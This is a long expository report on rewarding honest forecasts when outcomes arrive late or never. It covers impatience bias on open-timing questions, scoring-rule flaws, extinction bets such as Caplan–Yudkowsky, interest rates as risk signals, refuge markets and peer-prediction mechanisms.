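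Before any of these adjustments, 17.1% of the open-timing events that forecasters put at 25% actually happened, compared with 23.2% of the fixed-date events. After the adjustments, the average relationship between forecasts and results was:

Fixed-date: share of events that happened = −0.051 + 1.067 × forecast

Open-timing: share of events that happened = −0.041 + 0.938 × forecast

The slopes differ by 0.129, with a standard error of 0.012, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small difference between the two starting values is not statistically significant. The next table uses these lines to find the average forecast for events that happened equally often.

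| Share of events that happened | Average fixed-date forecast | Average open-timing forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The impossible 100.4% comes from fitting a straight line. Even when forecasters were almost certain of a "yes" on an open-timing question, the event happened at most about 90% of the time.

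The difference in slope grew from 0.095 in the raw data to 0.131 when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasters with themselves, and was 0.129 when they also balanced the topics. They estimate that forecasts on open-timing questions would have been at least 3.5% more accurate if they had been as well calibrated as those on fixed-date questions.

### Impatience or a belief in change?

The study is observational, and topic labels can't capture every difference between the two groups of questions. In particular, most open-timing questions are about whether something will change before a deadline. If people overestimate the chance of resignations, invasions and breakthroughs, their forecasts on these questions will be too high regardless of when the reward arrives.

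Hoga and Lehmann accept that they can't separate impatience from a cognitive bias closely tied to open-timing questions. Their main argument against such a bias rests on the 197 questions that could resolve early only as "no", which in effect ask about the opposite outcome. Impatient forecasters should give "yes" too low a probability on these questions, and on average forecasters did, though the pattern was less clear than for the main group. Hoga and Lehmann find it implausible that a cognitive bias would change direction on these questions.

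This is good evidence against a general habit of leaning toward "yes", but weaker evidence against an exaggerated belief in change, because someone who overestimates the chance that a prime minister will fall will also underestimate the chance that they will stay. The evidence against an exaggerated belief in change is a little stronger because most of the 197 questions were about sport, such as whether Germany would win the 2018 World Cup, and a team going out early is hardly a dramatic change. But the sample was too small and too concentrated on sport for Hoga and Lehmann to repeat their full analysis.

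The size of the gap also suggests that ordinary impatience isn't the whole explanation. Since half of the forecasts covered less than four months, suppose a "yes" typically arrived four months before a "no". At an annual discount rate of 5%, the earlier reward is worth only 1.6% more, which would raise a forecast of 32.9% to 33.3%. Raising it to 36.4% would take an annual rate of about 60%. Some people may lose interest in points that quickly, as the comment on CSET-Foretell suggests, but few would discount money so steeply.

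Hoga and Lehmann also repeated the analysis using only each person's first forecast on a question, and then only the last. When forecasters said 50%, open-timing events happened about five percentage points less often than fixed-date events among first forecasts, and three points less often among last forecasts. If impatience causes the gap, it should be larger for first forecasts, because the reward is further away. But an exaggerated belief in change could produce the same pattern if it fades as the months pass and nothing happens.

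An experiment could show why open-timing forecasts are too high by giving two groups the same question and paying one on resolution and the other at the deadline. An exaggerated belief in change would raise both groups' forecasts, while impatience would raise only the first group's. Until someone runs this experiment, readers have good reason to treat open-timing forecasts as somewhat too high, but can't be sure that changing the payment date would correct them.

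### A scoring flaw on some platforms

Sempere and Lawsen found a different flaw that rewarded even a perfectly patient forecaster for exaggerating an event's probability. It affected CSET-Foretell, Good Judgment Open and other platforms that used software from Cultivate Labs. These platforms averaged a forecaster's daily quadratic penalties and multiplied the result by the participation rate, the share of the question's lifetime for which the person had a forecast in place. If the event in a 100-day question happened after 10 days, someone who had forecast on all 10 got credit for 100% participation instead of 10%. Those 10 days therefore counted ten times as much as they would have if the question had run to its deadline.

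Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks' time and can't happen after that, but the question stays open for a year if the answer is "no". A forecaster states *g* for the first two weeks and zero afterwards. Those two weeks make up the whole score after a "yes" but only 2/52 of it after a "no", so the expected penalty is:

0.1 × (1 − g)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × g²

This is lowest when *g* is 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter relative to the whole question. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later, the best report for that day is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 for the forecaster's belief instead of 0.01.)

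Forecasters on Good Judgment Open sometimes seemed to follow this incentive. When the platform asked whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021, Sempere and Lawsen think the early forecasts were far too high. They doubt that anyone exaggerated on purpose. Forecasters may treat their scores as feedback and gradually adopt habits that improve them.

Good Judgment, the company behind the platform, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the problem during an earlier forecasting competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted against fixing it. Good Judgment's professional superforecasters work on a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. But the company recruits new superforecasters from the top 2% on the public site, so the flawed rule may have influenced who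 earned the title.

Metaculus removes the flaw by giving zeros for the days after an early resolution. It uses the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, a forecaster could start near 100%, while the question can only resolve "yes", and lower the forecast towards the deadline. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) had already announced a fix for the platform's treatment of early resolutions, and Sempere and Lawsen confirm that Metaculus handled them correctly in 2021. The flaw is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap that Hoga and Lehmann found.

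CSET-Foretell no longer exists. Its last successor, a programme at the research organisation RAND, has closed, leaving only a read-only archive. Good Judgment Open still used the flawed rule in 2021, and anyone who relies on its early forecasts should check whether the rule has changed.

### Can an organiser correct for impatience?

A reward that grows until the question resolves encourages honest forecasts only if it grows at the forecaster's own discount rate, so no single growth rate works for forecasters with different discount rates. In the 30-year example, suppose the reward grows by 5% a year. A forecaster who discounts at 5% will honestly report a 50% chance that the event happens by year 15. One who discounts at 10% will report 68%, and one who discounts at 2% will report 39%, because a later reward is now worth more to them.

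Hoga and Lehmann advise using fixed dates. An organiser who wants to know when China will invade Taiwan can ask whether it will have invaded by 1 January of a given year, and hold back the reward until that day even if an invasion comes sooner. Asking about several dates gives a rough timetable. But the organiser can't delay informal credit, because people will admire a commentator as soon as a warning comes true.

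Removing rewards would remove the formal incentive to exaggerate, but also the incentive to make an effort. It would also be hard to do completely, since the Metaculus forecasters were mostly competing for points and reputation. Correcting the forecasts afterwards is no easier, because a forecaster who publishes 68% could believe it, or could believe 50% and report 68% out of impatience. The organiser can't tell which without knowing how the forecaster discounts the future. The average gap on Metaculus can't safely be used to correct other forecasts, because Hoga and Lehmann don't expect it to be the same size in other settings.

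A newer approach scores a forecast on a set date, whether or not the event has happened. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, developed it at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology for forecasts such as when a river will flood. They use a version of the continuous ranked probability score that adds up penalties only up to the evaluation date. An organiser could collect forecasts for the next century and, after ten years, score the part of each forecast that covers those years.

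Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance within ten years and another gives it 10%, both spread evenly over the decade. If nothing has happened after ten years, their total penalties are 0.30 and 0.03. If the event happens at the end of year four, the penalties are about 3.8 and 5.2. Every forecaster gets a score on the same day, so impatient forecasters have no extra reason to favor "yes". Including cases where nothing has happened also avoids the bias that arises when evaluators score early only the events that have already happened.

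Taggart and colleagues show that this works for full sets of probabilities and for quantiles, such as the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. It doesn't work for the average date. Two forecasters might agree completely about the first ten years, while one expects any later event within 20 years and the other expects it in 1,000. Their average dates would be very different, but nothing in the first decade could show which forecaster was right. For the same reason, the score at year ten gives neither forecaster any incentive to think carefully about the other 90 years.

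### Extinction

Impatience raises a forecast when a "yes" would bring an early reward, but extinction brings no reward at all. That leaves only the incentive to lower the forecast, so the best report is zero, as it is under any scoring that can reward only survivors. Hoga and Lehmann's proof that reported dates come too early assumes that a reward never gains value by arriving later. Extinction questions violate this assumption because a reward is worthless whenever extinction happens and has value only if humanity survives to the deadline. Rewarding forecasters on fixed dates or scoring them in the interim doesn't help, because these methods can also reward only survivors.

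The two distortions can affect related questions on the same platform. Suppose a forecaster gives a new technology a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, spread evenly over that period, and thinks its arrival would have a 20% chance of immediately killing everyone. The overall chance of extinction is then 10%. The forecaster discounts future payments at 5%, and the platform pays when questions resolve.

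| | Honest probability | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technology arrives within 30 years | 50% | 65% |
| It kills everyone within 30 years | 10% | 0% |

If the technology were harmless, the forecaster's best report on arrival would be 70%. The risk of extinction lowers it to 65%, because the forecaster can't collect a reward for an arrival that kills everyone. If the deaths came years after the arrival, the forecaster could collect the reward first, and the best report would move back towards 70%. The best report would fall below the honest 50% only if the forecaster thought the technology had more than a 57% chance of killing everyone on arrival. At lower risks, if all of a platform's users followed their incentives, their forecasts would make the technology look completely safe and closer than they believed it to be.

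## Can paying the pessimist in advance repair the incentive?

Forecasters can also express their beliefs by trading. A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people usually read a price of 20 cents as a 20% probability. Suppose a market sells one contract that pays $1 if humanity has died out by 2100 and another that pays if it hasn't. The first contract is worthless because no one would be alive to collect. The second pays in exactly the futures where a safe bond paying $1 in 2100 is worth something, so it should cost the same as the bond. A trader who fears extinction will offer less for both, which leaves their relative price unchanged.

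Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, prove a general version of this. If two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors believe about futures in which money still has value, so the probability of extinction can't affect it.

The extinction contract probably wouldn't trade. To sell it for 3 cents, a trader has to put up the other 97 cents as security and wait until 2100 to collect $1. At 5% interest, that dollar is worth less than 3 cents today. Even a trader certain of survival would therefore want at least 97 cents for the contract, and no buyer has a reason to pay anything.

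### Distant prices on ordinary events

Delay also distorts prices on events that people will survive. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, model traders who would need $1.20 at resolution for each $1 they give up today. If a contract costs 80 cents, such a trader buys it only if she thinks the event is more than 96% likely, and bets against it, for 20 cents, only if she thinks the event is less than 76% likely. A trader who thinks it is 90% likely stays out, even though she considers the price too low. At high prices, more potential buyers than sellers drop out, and the reverse happens at low prices, so prices drift towards 50 cents.

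Page and Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a prediction site. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger when more than 100 days remained.

Paying interest on traders' positions should help. Intrade paid interest only on balances above $20,000, and the bias persisted. Two larger platforms have since begun paying interest on open positions, Kalshi in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, points out that too few long markets have resolved since then to measure the effect, and simulates it with language models as traders. In the simulation, extending a market from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72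 percentage points, and interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Traders put 62% of their wealth into the two-year market with interest and 17% without it.

The simulated bias is much smaller than the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen found, perhaps because the artificial traders were less fond of gambling than people are. Interest doesn't help with extinction questions, because it makes the survival contract a closer substitute for a bond but adds nothing to the value of the extinction contract.

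### The Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

A bet can avoid the problem if the pessimist gets the money first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the terms of such a bet between Caplan, an economist who considers extinction by artificial intelligence fanciful, and Yudkowsky, a writer who expects it. Caplan paid $100 at the start of 2017. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if artificial intelligence outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then. If either man dies first, his heirs inherit the claim or the debt, though Yudkowsky's heirs owe nothing unless he leaves them more than $200.

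Yudkowsky gains from the bet if $100 today is worth more to him than the repayment he expects to make. Let *p* be his probability that the world ends in time and *d* his discount factor for a dollar paid in 2030. He breaks even when:

100 = 200 × d × (1 − p), so p = 1 − 1/(2d)

With no discounting, the break-even belief is 50%. At a discount rate of 2% a year it falls to 35%, and at 5.5% it is about zero, because money invested at 5.5% doubles in 13 years. Caplan calls the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%.

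Yudkowsky's acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what he believes. Someone who sees no danger but needs cash might take the same deal as a loan. Yudkowsky also gave a motive unrelated to money. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky hoped to use that record to the world's advantage.

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second taker, Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Discounting matters less for this bet because it lasts less than four years, which the next table rounds up to four.

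| Pessimist's yearly discount rate | Break-even belief, 2017 bet | Break-even belief, 2026 bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | Worth taking at any belief | 27% |

Colbourn had already taken a larger bet on similar terms. His opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn or his heirs will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that advanced AI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom. Someone with those beliefs should find the terms very attractive, and the larger stake makes his acceptance stronger evidence that he holds them.

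Caplan remarks that he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and suspects that they don't take their own view seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom, but a weaker one to someone who puts the probability at 30% and would have a 70% chance of facing ruinous debts. Lenders also want security, but a prepaid bet benefits the pessimist only if the optimist trusts them to repay without it. If Yudkowsky had been required to set aside $200 in 2017 to guarantee the repayment, he would have had $100 less to spend before 2030 than if he had not bet, and the bet would have been worthless to him even if he was right.

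### A prepaid scoring rule

A single bet shows only whether someone's probability is above or below a threshold. An organiser who wants the probability itself could prepay a scoring rule in the same way. The following derivation is this report's own.

Take the quadratic reward, with *g* as the stated probability of extinction. The organiser immediately pays what the forecaster would have earned if extinction happened, 1 − (1 − g)². If humanity survives, the two settle the difference of 1 − 2g, which brings the total to the usual survivor's reward of 1 − g². To a forecaster who believes *p*, this is worth:

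1 − (1 − g)² + d(1 − p)(1 − 2g)

The slope in *g* is 2(1 − g) − 2d(1 − p), which is zero at:

g = 1 − d(1 − p)

The same answer holds for any strictly proper rule that the organiser prepays in this way. If *d* is 1, the forecaster does best by honestly reporting *p*. With a $1,000 reward, a forecaster who believes 20% and reports it gets $360 now and $600 more if humanity survives, an expected $840. Reporting zero earns nothing now and $1,000 on survival, an expected $800. Honesty therefore earns $40 more than reporting zero, whereas it earned $32 less when only survivors were paid.

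Discounting breaks the rule, because a higher report brings more money now and less later. With a discount rate of 5% a year over 30 years, the forecaster who believes the probability is 20% does best to report 81%. The organiser can correct this by dividing the later payment by the discount factor *d*, which here means multiplying it by 4.3.

A forecaster who reports more than 50% ends up owing the organiser money. If the organiser can't collect, everyone does best to report 100%, take the $1,000 and never repay. But the organiser can avoid debts by promising every surviving forecaster an extra $1,000, also divided by *d*, whatever they reported. This flat payment doesn't change which report is best. The forecaster who says 20% then gets $360 now and a promise of about $6,900 in 30 years, which the organiser can fund by investing $1,600 at 5%.

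The forecaster now has to trust the organiser to pay later. Under ordinary scoring, doubt about payment was harmless as long as it was the same for both outcomes, but here it affects only the later payment. A 10% chance that this payment never arrives would raise the forecaster's best report from 20% to 28%.

A bigger difficulty is that the organiser has to know *d*. The next table assumes that the organiser corrects for a discount rate of 5% and shows the best report for forecasters whose actual rates differ slightly.

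| True belief | Years until settlement | Forecaster discounts at 4% | At 5% | At 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5 | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| 20% | 30 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 1% | 5 | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| 1% | 30 | 0% | 1% | 26% |

An error of one percentage point in the discount rate is enough to ruin a 30-year forecast. If the forecaster believes the probability is 1%, the same error ruins even a five-year forecast.

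If the organiser offers forecasters a choice between money now and money in 30 years, their choices will reveal *d*(1 − *p*) rather than *d* alone, because they would receive the later money only if humanity survived. Someone who discounts at 5% a year and sees a 20% chance of extinction will choose the same way as someone who discounts at 5.8% and sees no chance of it. The organiser could measure impatience over a short period that the forecaster considers safe and assume that it stays the same afterwards, but the table shows how accurate that assumption would have to be.

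The incentive also fails if the forecaster can easily sell the organiser's promise or borrow against it. Suppose they can do so at 5% interest. An honest report of 20% is then worth $360 plus $1,600, or $1,960 in cash today, while a report of zero earns a promise that sells for $2,000. A buyer will pay as much for the promise as for a bond, since both are worthless after extinction, so the forecaster does best by reporting zero whatever they believe. In practice, few people can borrow for 30 years against a forecasting prize, and the organiser could make the promise non-transferable.

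### Do interest rates reveal expected catastrophe?

An ordinary loan is also a prepaid bet, since the borrower gets money now and repays it only if humanity survives. If many people expected extinction, they would want to borrow more and save less, and interest rates would rise. In a forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expectations of extremely fast growth would also raise rates, because people who expect to be rich have less reason to save. Because 30- to 50-year interest rates were low at the time, they concluded that either transformative artificial intelligence was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong.

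Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + (growth of consumption) / σ

Here σ measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. With impatience of 1% a year and σ equal to 1, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A yearly risk of extinction acts as extra impatience and raises the rate by roughly the size of the risk.

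Interest rates are therefore an imprecise measure of extinction risk. Spread evenly over 30 years, a 20% chance of extinction adds only about 0.75 percentage points to the yearly rate, and a 1% chance adds about 0.03. In the podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. If investors expect 1% growth, the formula explains 2 points of that rate, and a 20% chance of extinction could explain the remaining 0.75. If they expect 2% growth, nothing is left for extinction risk to explain. Halperin claims only that the rate rules out a confident expectation of something like 30% growth soon. He says even an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect.

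Some objections concern only the effect of growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues accept that if growth brings new products that keep an extra dollar as useful as ever, people have no reason to save less, and expected growth won't raise rates. The prospect of extinction would still raise them, unless neither savers nor financial markets foresaw it.

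The newest evidence comes from a paper by Andrews and Farboodi, revised in July 2026, that examined 30 releases of major artificial intelligence models between November 2022 and December 2025. US government bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This is puzzling because yields should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of either faster growth or greater danger. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general artificial intelligence sooner.

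In the simplest model, each release would have had to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points, or else lower expected growth. Over 30 releases that comes to almost 3 points a year, which is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations. They also compare ordinary government bonds with inflation-linked ones. The chance of extinction can't affect the ratio of the two prices, yet the ratio changed around the time of the releases, so a change in that chance can't be the full explanation.

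Alternatively, artificial intelligence may enrich shareholders while people who buy safe bonds fall behind and save more. In a model by Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), this drives the safe interest rate to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) suggests instead that good news about growth makes US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no matching pattern in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts against that idea. Economists still disagree about whether good news for artificial intelligence should raise or lower interest rates, so nobody can extract a probability of extinction from those rates.

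### Tickets to a refuge

In *Refuge Markets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson proposed selling tickets to a shelter in a mine, stocked with food and power for years. Each ticket would give its holder a place there on a given date, and traders would buy and sell the tickets years ahead. A ticket's price should rise with the chance of a disaster near its date. If the disaster happens, the holder benefits by staying alive, so nobody has to pay out winnings afterwards.

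The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. *Compare Refuge, Resort*, a later post, corrects for this by pairing each refuge with an equally spartan resort that offers no protection. The number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket indicates the danger. Hanson also suggests tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy, such as a geoengineering programme. If refuge tickets were cheaper relative to resort tickets with the programme than without it, that would suggest traders thought the programme made a disaster less likely.

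Suppose a stay at the resort is worth $100, the refuge would raise a guest's chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points, and the guest would pay $1 million for certain survival. A refuge ticket that sells for $600 then implies a 0.1% chance of disaster during the stay. But if the guest would pay $5 million, the same price implies 0.02%. Some people might not want to outlive everyone they know, and the prices they would pay would imply almost no danger.

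One reader objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets. In a later post, Hanson answers a similar worry, that administrators might refuse to honour the tickets. He says there only needs to be a substantial chance that they will honour them, and that comparisons between policies stay sound unless a policy changes that chance. This seems right for comparing policies, but it leaves the absolute level of risk uncertain.

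Refuge tickets are better suited to disasters that some people survive. A disaster can add to the price of a ticket only if the refuge improves its guests' chances of surviving it. If the only danger were a disaster that killed everyone, including the people in the refuge, refuge and resort tickets would sell for the same amount, however likely extinction was.

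## How can answers be rewarded when nobody can check them?

An organiser who can't wait for the truth can compare people's answers with each other instead. The organiser can then pay them the same day, so neither a long delay nor extinction reduces the payment's value. But the other answers may be lazy or wrong, and someone who earns money by matching them has a reason to give whatever answer others are likely to give.

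### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two people when they give the same answer. In the ESP game, released online in 2004, two players saw the same picture and scored points when both typed the same word. The game collected labels for more than 100 million images. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

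Waggoner and Chen prove that paying people for agreement gives them a stable reason to report only common knowledge, meaning what both know, what both know that both know, and so on. Even that can fail if each person tries to work out what the other will say. In an example with their numbers, retold here with scientific papers, 40% of papers are sound, 35% have a subtle error and 25% have a blatant one. Alice can tell whether a paper is flawed, but not whether other people would notice the flaw. Bob notices only blatant errors. Each says "sound" or "flawed", and the organiser pays them if they agree.

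1. Bob starts by assuming that Alice will be honest. If he sees no error, he thinks the paper is 53% likely to be sound (40 out of 75), so he says "sound". If he sees a blatant error, he says "flawed".
2. Alice works this out. When she finds a flaw, she thinks there is a 58% chance (35 out of 60) that Bob has missed it, so she says "sound" too.
3. Bob now expects Alice to say "sound" every time, so he does the same.

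Both end up calling every paper sound, although 60% are flawed. They do this even when the error is blatant and both know about it.

A better payment rule can't solve the problem in general. Waggoner and Chen prove that no mechanism of this kind can guarantee a strict incentive to reveal more than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about what the respondents know. If Alice notices something unrelated to what anyone else has seen, the others' answers won't vary with it, so a payment based on those answers can't reward her for reporting it.

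### Scoring against the crowd's average

For probability forecasts, an organiser can use the quadratic score but replace the outcome with an estimate from the crowd. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggest this in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* for questions such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030. If *c* is the crowd's estimate, the reward for reporting *g* is 1 − (g − c)². They prove that this score is strictly proper exactly when the estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true probability. A forecaster who believes the estimate is unbiased therefore expects the highest reward from reporting honestly.

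A plain average usually doesn't meet this condition. Suppose many reviewers separately examine a scientific claim that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that the others don't see. The signal is favourable 80% of the time if the claim is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. All the reviewers know these figures and start with the same 50% belief that the claim is sound, their common prior.

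A reviewer with favourable evidence believes the claim is 73% likely to be sound (0.40 / 0.55), and one with unfavourable evidence believes 22% (0.10 / 0.45). The reviewer who believes 73% expects about a third of the others to have unfavourable evidence and report 22%, and so expects their reports to average only 56%. If that reviewer reports 56% to match the average, the others have reason to move their reports closer to the middle too.

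| | Report after favourable evidence | Report after unfavourable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest belief | 73% | 22% |
| Best report if the others are honest | 56% | 43% |
| Best report if the others do that | 51% | 48% |
| Where this reasoning ends | 50% | 50% |

Everyone ends up repeating the prior and earning a perfect score. Waggoner and Chen prove that this reasoning always leads to the common-knowledge average when rewards fall with the squared distance between people's answers.

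Witkowski and colleagues reduce the bias by pushing the average towards 0 or 1. If the average is *m*, their estimate is m² / [m² + (1 − m)²]. In the example, a large honest crowd would average 63% for a sound claim and 37% for an unsound one. The formula changes these to 74% and 26%. If the others are honest, a reviewer who believes 73% then does best to report 61%, compared with 56% without the adjustment, so shading is still rewarded but the best report is closer to the reviewer's belief.

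The method works better for ranking forecasters who had no reason to game it. Witkowski and colleagues applied it to 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They compared 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. When calculated from 30 questions, the crowd-based score identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for a score based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the crowd-based score did slightly better, probably because luck heavily affects a score based on so few outcomes.

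Lehmann describes a variant called reciprocal scoring, which divides people into groups and rewards each group for having a median forecast close to another group's. Two large groups should have similar evidence, so their honest medians should be close. But the groups could match just as well by repeating a well-known published estimate.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays people for how well their answers predict someone else's, which is different from paying them to match. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, designed it mainly for product ratings and academic reviews, but they also had in mind outcomes that arrive too late to motivate anyone. For the scientific claim, it works like this:

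1. The organiser knows the common prior and how often each signal appears for sound and unsound claims.
2. A reviewer reports only whether their evidence was favourable.
3. The organiser calculates what that report implies about the evidence of another reviewer, chosen for comparison. After a favourable report, the chance that the other signal is favourable is 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3, or 66%. After an unfavourable report, it is 0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.3, or 41%.
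4. The organiser treats this figure as the reviewer's forecast of the other reviewer's answer, and applies a proper scoring rule to it.

With the $1,000 quadratic reward, the payments are:

| Reviewer's answer | Forecast it implies | Payment if the other says "favourable" | Payment if the other says "unfavourable" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | 66% | $887 | $560 |
| Unfavourable | 41% | $653 | $831 |

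If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer with favourable evidence expects $777 for reporting it truthfully and $713 for lying. A reviewer with unfavourable evidence expects $758 for honesty and $694 for lying. In both cases, lying lowers the expected payment by $64, which is $1,000 times the square of the gap between the two implied forecasts.

The general proof uses the same idea. If one reviewer is honest and the other answers honestly too, the organiser assigns the second reviewer the forecast they would have chosen themselves. Under a strictly proper rule, any other forecast earns less on average. Each person therefore does best by being honest as long as the others are, which is called a truthful equilibrium. The only condition on the evidence is that different signals imply different forecasts.

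Paying reviewers for matching answers would also have worked in this example, because a reviewer with unfavourable evidence expects 59% of the others to have it too. Peer prediction does better when one answer is much more common. Suppose 90% of claims are sound. A reviewer with unfavourable evidence then expects 66% of the others to say "favourable", so paying $1,000 for a match would earn them an average of $660 for lying and $340 for honesty. Peer prediction treats an unfavourable answer as a forecast that 66% of the others will say "favourable", and a favourable answer as a forecast of 78%. The reviewer believes 66%, so lying costs them about $14 on average.

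Peer prediction can also pay for effort. In the original example with equal odds, a reviewer who doesn't read the paper maximises their expected payment by answering "favourable", which earns $740 on average. Reading the paper and answering honestly earns $768 on average, or $28 more. If reading takes $100 worth of time, the organiser has to multiply the payments by about three and a half to make it worthwhile.

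### What the organiser has to know

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior and the signal frequencies from past ratings. This is reasonable for films or restaurants, but a new kind of risk has no past ratings. If the organiser's figures differ from a reviewer's, the organiser will calculate the wrong forecast, and the reviewer may do better by lying to correct it. To avoid this, Miller and colleagues propose asking reviewers for their beliefs before they see the evidence. The Bayesian truth serum instead asks people to predict how others will answer, so the organiser doesn't need to know the prior.

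A reviewer can also be tempted to misreport her opinion when she knows something about the other reviewers that the organiser hasn't asked for. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who knows some computer science. She dislikes a proposal but can tell that the computer scientists will love it. If the organiser asks only for her own opinion and compares it with a computer scientist's, she has a reason to praise the proposal. Asking her separately how the proposal looks to each discipline would remove much of this temptation.

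### Can everyone earn more by ignoring the evidence?

In the original example, reviewers who agree to say "favourable" every time earn $887 each without reading anything, while honest reviewers earn an average of $768. The agreement is stable because anyone who breaks it by saying "unfavourable" earns only $653. An agreement to say "unfavourable" every time is also stable, and pays $831.

Economists call such arrangements uninformative equilibria because the answers reveal nothing about the evidence. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings for the simplest case, in which two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report only their own signals. Any payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium in this case also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

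Reviewers can also swap the labels, saying "favourable" when they mean "unfavourable" and vice versa. If everyone else does this, each reviewer earns the most by doing it too. In the example, swapping pays $763 on average, only about $6 less than honesty. If favourable and unfavourable evidence were equally reliable, the two would pay the same, and the organiser would see the same pattern of answers either way. Swapping seems unlikely in practice, because reviewers would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing, but it shows that the organiser is trusting them to use the labels correctly.

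These problems are closely related to a limit on any such scheme. A strategy is dominant if no other does better, whatever other people do. Honesty is dominant under an ordinary proper scoring rule for someone who only wants to maximize their expected score, because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's answer. Suppose honesty were also dominant when one reviewer's payment depends on another's answer to the same question.

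If the other reviewer always says "favourable", a reviewer's evidence doesn't change what each answer pays. Honesty can then be a best choice after both kinds of evidence only if the two answers pay the same. The same is true if the other reviewer always says "unfavourable". So for honesty to be a best choice in both cases, the reviewer's answer can't affect the payment. A flat fee meets this condition, but it doesn't reward honesty.

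### Comparing answers to many questions

By asking several similar questions, an organiser can distinguish informed agreement from agreement between people who give the same answer every time. Reviewers who have read the papers agree more often about the same claim than about different claims, while reviewers who always say "favourable" agree equally often about both. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, therefore reward two people for agreeing on a shared question, but subtract the agreement expected by chance, estimated from their answers to other questions.

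The next table applies this to the scientific claims, with $1,000 for each full point of difference between the two rates of agreement.

| What the two reviewers do | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement on different claims | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are honest | 63% | 50.5% | $125 |
| Both always say "favourable" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | $0 |
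| Both swap the labels | 63% | 50.5% | $125 |
| Only one swaps the labels | 37% | 49.5% | −$125 |

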